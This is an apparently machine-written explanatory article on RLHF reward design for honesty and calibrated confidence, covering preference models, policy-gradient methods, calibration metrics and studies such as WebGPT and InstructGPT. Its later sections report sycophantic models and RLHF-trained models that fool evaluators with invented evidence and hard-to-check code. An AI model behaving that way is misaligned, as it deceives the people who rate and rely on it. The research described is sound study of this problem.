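# Rewarding honesty and calibrated confidence in reinforcement learning from human feedback

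## What the reward controls and how honesty is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A model fresh from pretraining predicts the next word of text from the internet, and will continue a false statement about as readily as a true one. RLHF changes that behaviour by sampling answers, giving each a number called the reward, and raising the probability of answers that scored well. Truth affects this training only through the reward. If people give higher marks to a fluent guess than to an admission of ignorance, training makes fluent guesses more common. Most attempts to make models more honest through RLHF therefore try to change what earns reward. Judging these attempts takes some knowledge of how the reward affects the model and what can be measured afterwards.

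### From human comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that became standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them. InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six.

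*Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject gives an example of a comparison. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other offers something vague about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The dataset records only that choice and not the reason for it, so a single bit combines the effects of accuracy, tone, length and apparent confidence.

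A reward model learns from these picks to predict which answer people would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for contests between pairs, turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

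Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimizing the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

When the preferred answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability of that preference is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap. Scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt against each other, but don't measure whether any of them is correct. Where labelers cannot check a claim and tend to prefer the more confident version, minimizing this loss trains the reward model to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

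### The objective

The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule $\pi_\theta$ that gives each possible answer a probability. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is there to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring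 answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a confident false answer and an honest "I'm not sure", and the reward model scores the confident one higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the false answer takes 88% of the probability that the two share. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor exceeds 22,000. A modest error in the reward can thus become near-certain behaviour if the penalty is weak.

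### How the policy moves

Computing that solution directly would mean summing over every possible text, so training approaches it in small steps. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook that accompanies the course, reduces the policy-gradient family of methods to one line, which for a whole answer reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

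The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is the answer's reward minus a baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. The main algorithms differ largely in how they obtain the baseline and limit each update.

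PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that learns to predict, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the reward still to come. It also caps the step. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

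With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good answer gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out, named after the older REINFORCE algorithm) does not use the value network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. For example, if four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of $1 - 0 = 1$, and each failure has an advantage of $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$.

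GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group and then usually divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The same four answers now have advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The division changes how much easy and hard questions affect the model's update, which matters for calibration. GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping. Under both RLOO and GRPO, a question has no effect on the update if every sampled answer earns the same reward.

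DPO (direct preference optimization) removes the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the reward appears as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and the pairwise loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

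Here $h_\theta(y)$ replaces the reward model's score, and it is high for answers that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does.

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and makes larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Making a model more honest with DPO therefore depends on which pairs are chosen.

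### Rewards from people and rewards from an answer key

The reward in these formulas doesn't have to come from people. A program can compare the answer $y$ with a known correct answer $y^*$ and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is a checked reward, though the literature mostly says "verifiable reward" and calls the training RLVR instead of RLHF. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes it as "Same RL loop, different reward source". Automatic graders, which are language models that mark an answer against a reference or a list of criteria, fall between human and checked rewards.

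A reward model can score an essay or medical advice that has no answer key, but its score predicts human approval, so a policy can raise it by becoming more persuasive. A checked reward is much harder to influence with style, but it covers only questions with known answers and measures only whether the response matches them. Lambert observes that checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimization and that many recipes using them drop the KL penalty. Without that penalty, no explicit term in the objective preserves any tendency the reference model had to admit doubt if the reward ignores it.

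### Three properties that often go under one name

*Honesty* in everyday use covers several things that can come apart. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI speech, separates two of them in logical notation, where $S$ is any statement:

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,\big(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)\big) \qquad \text{Honest}: \forall S\,\big(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\big)$$

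A statement is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system internally represents as true. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a user simply asks for the capital and the model answers "Sydney", the answer is honest but untruthful. If a user asks it to mislead a rival in a quiz and it answers "Canberra", which it represents as wrong, the answer is true but dishonest.

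A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Sydney" and says it is 30% confident. That confidence may still be well calibrated, but checking it requires many answers. If about 30 of every 100 answers given at 30% confidence are correct, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 10 are, it is overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the general condition as $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$. Because this condition compares confidence with outcomes rather than with the model's beliefs, a model can be sincerely overconfident, and training that fixes its calibration does not necessarily make it more honest.

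Truthfulness is the easiest of these to measure, given an answer key. Measuring honesty requires knowing what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues did not attempt this because they considered the model a "big black box", and measured truthfulness instead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, approximate the belief from behaviour. They ask about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as the belief $B$. They then ask in a setting that gives the model a reason to say something false, and extract its claim $S$. If $S \neq B$, they count a lie. They score accuracy separately by comparing $B$ with the truth.

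Their definition of lying also requires that the speaker intend the listener to accept the statement. They build this intent into the prompts and do not check for it in each case. *Truthful AI* reserves "lie" for false statements selected for the speaker's benefit, partly to avoid depending on beliefs. Under that definition, "Canberra" would not be a lie.

In the behavioural approach, a model that gave the same deliberate falsehood under neutral questioning would look merely mistaken, and this gap seems hard to close. Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states, can sometimes help, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Claims about the model's own conduct are sometimes easier to check. If a model reports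 that it ran a test, a log of its actions may show whether it did.

*Truthful AI* points out that a system that makes no statements trivially satisfies both definitions. Similarly, MASK does not count dodging a question as lying. An honesty score therefore means little without a measure of how often the model gives a useful answer.

### Measuring stated confidence

Three measures are common in work on calibration. All of them require marking each answer right or wrong, which is easy for a quiz question but crude for an essay.

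Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Take ten answers, five of them correct, with confidences that fall into three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
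|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.14, and every gap here reflects overconfidence. A real test needs far more than ten answers, because accuracy within a small bin is mostly luck. The ECE also depends somewhat on how the answers are binned, since overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

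AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

The ten answers contain 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Each of the three correct answers at 0.9 ranks above four wrong ones and ties with one, for 4.5 points. Each of the two at 0.6 ranks above two and ties with two, for 3 points. The total is 19.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.78.

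The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being correct is $p$, its expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, a property that later allowed researchers to use it as a reward. For the ten answers it comes to 0.196.

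Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states 50% confidence every time. Half the answers are correct, so its single occupied bin has no gap and its ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes this degenerate case as a reason to report both numbers. If accuracy on new questions were 48%, the ECE would still be only 0.02, but the constant confidence wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Conversely, dividing the first model's confidences by 100 preserves their order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but every confidence falls to 1% or less even though half the answers are correct.

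| Confidence on the same ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, as above | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.196 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| First row divided by 100 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.492 |

The Brier score ranks the first model best because it responds to both properties. It equals the squared calibration gap (0.021 for the first model) plus the variance of the outcomes (0.25), minus a term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.075). The variance term is a weakness because it depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. An improvement in the Brier score after training may therefore come partly from higher accuracy.

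### Why the simplest reward favours guessing

The ordinary checked reward contains none of these quantities. It is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being correct, guessing has an expected reward of $p$ and abstaining has a reward of 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only 0.01. Changing the scale does not help. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the binary reward as +1 for correct and −1 otherwise, so abstaining has a reward of −1 and guessing has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, which is again higher whenever $p$ is above zero. The reward also does not depend on confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess earns the same as a well-founded answer.

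In the earlier group of four, suppose the answer with reward 1 was a lucky guess, one of the others was an abstention and two were wrong. Under GRPO the abstention has an advantage of −0.58, the same as the errors, so the update makes it less likely. If the guess had been wrong, all four rewards would be 0 and there would be no update. An abstention never gets a higher advantage than a wrong answer in the same group. A KL penalty can slow the loss of abstentions if the reference model abstains, and a reward model may score an admission of ignorance well if the raters did. When the reward comes only from checking the answer, the designer has to change the reward itself, either by scoring an error below an abstention or by scoring the stated confidence along with the answer.

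## Truthfulness judged by human raters, 2021 to 2024

The first attempts to reward truthfulness changed what raters saw and what companies told them to look for, while keeping the same training algorithm. When comparing two answers, raters were to count truth as one of the qualities that made an answer better. This works only to the extent that raters can tell true answers from false ones, which OpenAI's first effort tried to make easier.

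### Answers with sources attached

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could send search queries, follow links and save quotations, then write an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so a typical rater would not have known the answer. The quotations let the rater judge whether a source supported each claim without doing any research.

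The model first learned to imitate people using the browser. A reward model trained on comparisons of answers was then used to improve its answers through either PPO or best-of-64 sampling. In best-of-64 sampling, the model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the top one, with no further training. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

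The team tested WebGPT's truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions, such as those about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, compared with 94% and 87% for people. Another 21% of WebGPT's answers were true but told the reader little.

However, the raters mostly judged whether claims were supported, which is different from whether they were true. Nakano and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that raters find convincing even where those sources misrepresent the balance of evidence, and they thought they already saw signs of this.

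### InstructGPT's labelling instructions

InstructGPT had no browser, so its labelers had to rely on their own knowledge and whatever they could look up. OpenAI told them to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers for training. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a more helpful answer could rank above a more truthful one. Labelers also agreed only about 73% of the time, which limited how precisely any reward model could learn their priorities.

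Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT's output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size.

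These comparisons use the raw pretrained model as the baseline, so they combine the effect of imitating human answers with the effect of the reward. When Ouyang and colleagues separated the two stages, the model trained only to imitate human answers made up less information on those input-bound tasks than the models that went on to RLHF. Labelers still preferred the RLHF models overall.

### GPT-4's calibration

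OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to the letter of an answer, not as a number it wrote down. The pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, it rose about tenfold to 0.074.

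The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70% to one option and 30% to another on many questions, so the first option is correct 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the more likely option higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds again grow by a factor of 7.4, and the 70% becomes 95%. The model still picks the same option and is still right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident by 25 points.

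It is unclear whether this happened to GPT-4, because the comparison covers all of post-training and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the supervised step before it. Chatbot users also never see these token probabilities, and a model whose probabilities are distorted could in principle still be trained to write sensible percentages beside its answers. The pretrained result is perhaps more useful for designing a reward, because it shows that the model already had information about which answers were likely to be right before post-training.

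### Schulman's argument for reinforcement learning

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead author of PPO, based an argument on that kind of self-knowledge in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he treated the pretrained network as a store of facts, a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. Training the network to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars* teaches it only to report a fact it already stores. But training it to name the Han Solo spin-off film, when *Solo* was not in the pretraining data, teaches it to make up a plausible title.

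The reverse error is also possible, because a demonstration of "I don't know" trains the network to give that response even if it has already learned the answer. The people who write demonstrations can't see what the network has learned, so they can't avoid either error. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, as with Alpaca, an open model trained on answers from an OpenAI model. The small model learns to answer as assertively as the larger one but has less knowledge.

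Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, as opposed to creative requests and questions about a supplied text. Supervised training on facts the model doesn't know is harmful when the model generalizes, because the better it generalizes from such examples, the more it learns to make things up. Only memorizing those facts would do no harm. Under reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and then receives a score. Invented answers are mostly wrong, so they score badly over time, and the designer doesn't need to know what the model knows.

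The model needs some usable sense of its own uncertainty. Schulman thought that models have this, at least for simple questions, and the pretrained GPT-4's calibration supports his view. He would still use imitation to teach the model phrases for expressing doubt or challenging a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to use them.

In the talk he proposed an order of rewards. A correct answer without a hedge earns the most, followed by a correct answer with a hedge, then declining to answer, then a hedged wrong answer, with a confident wrong answer at the bottom. The order does not yet determine what a model should do at a given level of certainty, which depends on the numbers. Let a confident answer earn $a$ if correct and $-b$ if wrong, and a hedged one $c$ or $-d$, with $a > c$ and $b > d$. Declining earns 0. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected rewards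 are

$$\text{confident}: \; pa - (1-p)b \qquad\qquad \text{hedged}: \; pc - (1-p)d$$

A confident answer is better than declining when $p$ exceeds $b/(a+b)$, and a hedged answer is better than declining when $p$ exceeds $d/(c+d)$. Hedging is the best choice for some values of $p$ only if its threshold is the lower of the two. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 2$, which respects the order, both thresholds are 80%. A model that maximized this reward would then have no reason to hedge, because declining is best below 80% and answering confidently is best above it. Reducing $d$ to 1 makes hedging the best choice between about 67% and 86%.

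Goldberg suggested a simpler scheme that gives correct answers a very high score, abstentions a medium-low score and errors a strongly negative score, but said it would not be easy to get right. He also noted that training can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so the model first needs some supervised examples of abstention, which risk making it abstain too often. From 2024 onward, researchers used both proposals in abstention rewards with specific numerical values.

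### Objections to the argument

Commenters on Goldberg's essay pointed to InstructGPT, where the model trained only by imitation made things up less than the one trained with RLHF. One called Goldberg's account "very handwavy and unconvincing". Another replied that the difference was small and held only for the largest model. I think the objection is weaker than it looks because the InstructGPT figures come from tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text, a case Goldberg had set aside. The figures do show that a reward learned from raters can make a model invent more, whereas the argument for reinforcement learning requires a reward that penalizes invention.

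A second objection in the comments was that ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights, so the network may learn the new fact rather than learn to bluff. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, give this some support and suggest another source of error. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. It learned about 95% of the new facts, but as it did so, its accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

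To find the cause of the original 15-point loss, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers. Both kinds make the model assert something it did not know, so they should lower accuracy by similar amounts if the cause is a general habit of asserting. With 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the name-like places and 2.1 for the identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points and at most 4, respectively. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Adding a penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier snapshot reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points.

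This is good evidence for interference, but it tests only part of Schulman's claim. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only where the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman was worried that the model would learn to bluff, instead of admitting ignorance, on questions whose answers it never knew. Both effects could be real. Kaplan and colleagues' result on Alpaca's training data has the same limitation, because accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, which shows forgetting but not necessarily bluffing.

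Schulman himself had doubts about the reward. Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements, and a single score doesn't show which are wrong. Labelers often lack the information to check a claim. A reward model trained on rankings also learns which answer people prefer without learning how much better it is. In the Bradley-Terry model, a large gap in score means that people would almost always pick the same answer, which can happen whether the other answer contains a clumsy phrase or a dangerous falsehood. He said that in practice RLHF captured human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

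### Agreement with the user

An answer can sound right to people because it matches their own opinion. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user, or to change its answer to match what the user seems to believe, regardless of the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human preference data published by Anthropic. They found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which of two answers people preferred. They also found that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

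Training on such choices therefore rewards agreement. The resulting model can be dishonest as well as untruthful. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes cases in which a model endorses a clearly wrong answer despite being aware that it is wrong. Human preferences are not the only possible cause, since models also learn from ordinary text in which people defer to each other, but a reward for agreement cannot correct this behavior.

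*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to agree with false statements also distorts its confidence on unrelated questions. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model: the original, one fine-tuned on correct trivia answers, and one trained with GRPO to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The GRPO reward came from a keyword rule, not from human ratings. A reply earned +1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". All three versions then answered 1,000 MMLU questions. The experiment measured their confidence from the probabilities they gave the four options, as in the GPT-4 comparison.

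| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Permutation tests gave $p = 0.38$ against the original and $p = 0.41$ against the trivia version, so gaps this large would appear by chance about 40% of the time. "Collapse" overstates a rise of 0.006. After Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities, the sycophantic version had a lower ECE (0.042) than the original (0.060), though a slightly higher one than the trivia version (0.037).

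The null result leaves the link from sycophancy to miscalibration unproven but still plausible. The training was short, and Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The original model also tended to correct the planted answers, so training had to reverse that tendency. The keyword rule was crude too. A reply that repeated the planted answer to correct it could earn the full +1 if it avoided listed words such as "wrong" and "actually", so it is hard to know how sycophantic the trained model became.

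### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In a second 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists three sources of reward model error that he identified: the model may be unable to represent the preferences exactly, it may overfit its training set, and the policy may optimize too hard against it. All three concern how well the reward model predicts raters' preferences. The raters' own mistakes are a separate problem, because a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would reproduce the mistakes.

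Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: the true reward, which is whether the answer is correct, the judgement of a human evaluator, and the automatic reward used in training. They trained models with PPO on tasks with known correct answers and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which model had produced which.

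One task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two different reward models, one learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task and the other from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes for each question and could read the passage.

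The other task was APPS, a set of programming problems, with DeepSeek-Coder at 7 billion parameters as the policy. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people tend to check a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This checked reward used an incomplete check to imitate human ratings. It correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The evaluators were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

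| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column is the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues computed it on questions that both the old and the new model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty could not explain the rise. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not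 explain it either.

Both models invented evidence in their written arguments, but the evaluators often found the original model's inventions irrelevant or absurd, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and one included made-up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original's passed 58.3% of the full set and tended to fail the evaluator's first test.

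Persuasion may not fully explain the first row, where approval rose by 6 points and evaluators' errors by almost 16. If accuracy was constant, evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers, an increase equal to roughly 5% of all outputs. More convincing arguments alone would have led them to accept more correct answers too. In the other two rows, the change in rejected correct answers is close to zero.

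### Training on correctness instead

In an appendix experiment, Wen and colleagues changed only the reward. They trained the same policies on true correctness, which meant making the right choice on the reading task or passing every test on the programming task. People then evaluated the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, which indicates that the training procedure worked and that the reward caused the earlier failure to improve. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before.

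The two tasks reached this result in different ways. Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, evaluators chose "unsure" more often because the arguments were unconvincing. The reward had not depended on the arguments, so training had not improved them. The experiment shows that a checked reward can remove the pressure to persuade, but not that it makes explanations honest. Explanations that don't affect the reward could still have other faults.

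It is also unclear whether any of these models were dishonest in the sense of asserting what they represented as false. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code (AUROC 0.993), but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. It may have missed the relevant signal, or there may have been no signal because the model did not represent its programs as wrong. A policy can learn to use a style of argument that earns reward without representing any particular conclusion as false.

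### The time limit and the choice of tasks

Three minutes is very little time for the reading task, since a 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words and reading all of it would require several times a normal pace. Even before RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 43% and 41% of the time when choosing between two options, which is close to guessing. Evaluators with so little time have to rely on the model's argument, and a model that argues better will persuade them. Wen and colleagues respond that much real feedback comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison. This is a fair defence of the design as a representation of crowdsourced rating, but the results are less informative about paid experts who have several hours and a search engine.

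The time limit applied to the final evaluators, but the people whose judgements shaped the task-specific reward model had no limit and were told to do their best. That reward still produced the largest rise in false positives. Giving raters more time therefore doesn't guarantee a safe reward, although the experiment doesn't show how many of the resulting arguments would have fooled evaluators who had no time limit.

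Another problem with the reading task is that the model may have been trained without the full passage. Wen and colleagues list the training input as the question and the answer options, with no mention of the passage, and Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, fewer than the average passage contains. They also describe arguments that quote the passage, so part of it may have been included. But without the full text, the model can't reliably find the right answer, and the reward model can score little besides how the argument sounds. Better persuasion is then almost the only way to raise the reward. If the model had been able to solve the task, the same training might have improved accuracy along with approval, because being right is often the easiest way to convince someone.

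The programming result avoids this objection, since the model was given the whole problem and the evaluators could run the code. However, its reward was a proxy for human judgement that any program could satisfy by handling two easy cases. Both policies were also small by the standards of 2026, and the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF misleads careful raters of much stronger models. More generally, approval and accuracy can change independently, so a developer who measures only approval will see an improvement whether or not accuracy has improved.

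## Rewards from checking the claims in long answers, 2023 to 2026

When raters approve wrong answers because they lack the time or knowledge to check them, a machine can do the checking instead. A language model first splits a long answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one fact, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello". A second model compares each claim with an encyclopedia article or web search results and marks it as supported or unsupported. The share of supported claims, called factual precision, then serves as a reward or determines which of two answers is preferred. This method uses automatic graders and no human preferences, whereas WebGPT relied on human raters to judge whether sources supported an answer and to compare whole answers.

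### Preference pairs from a fact check

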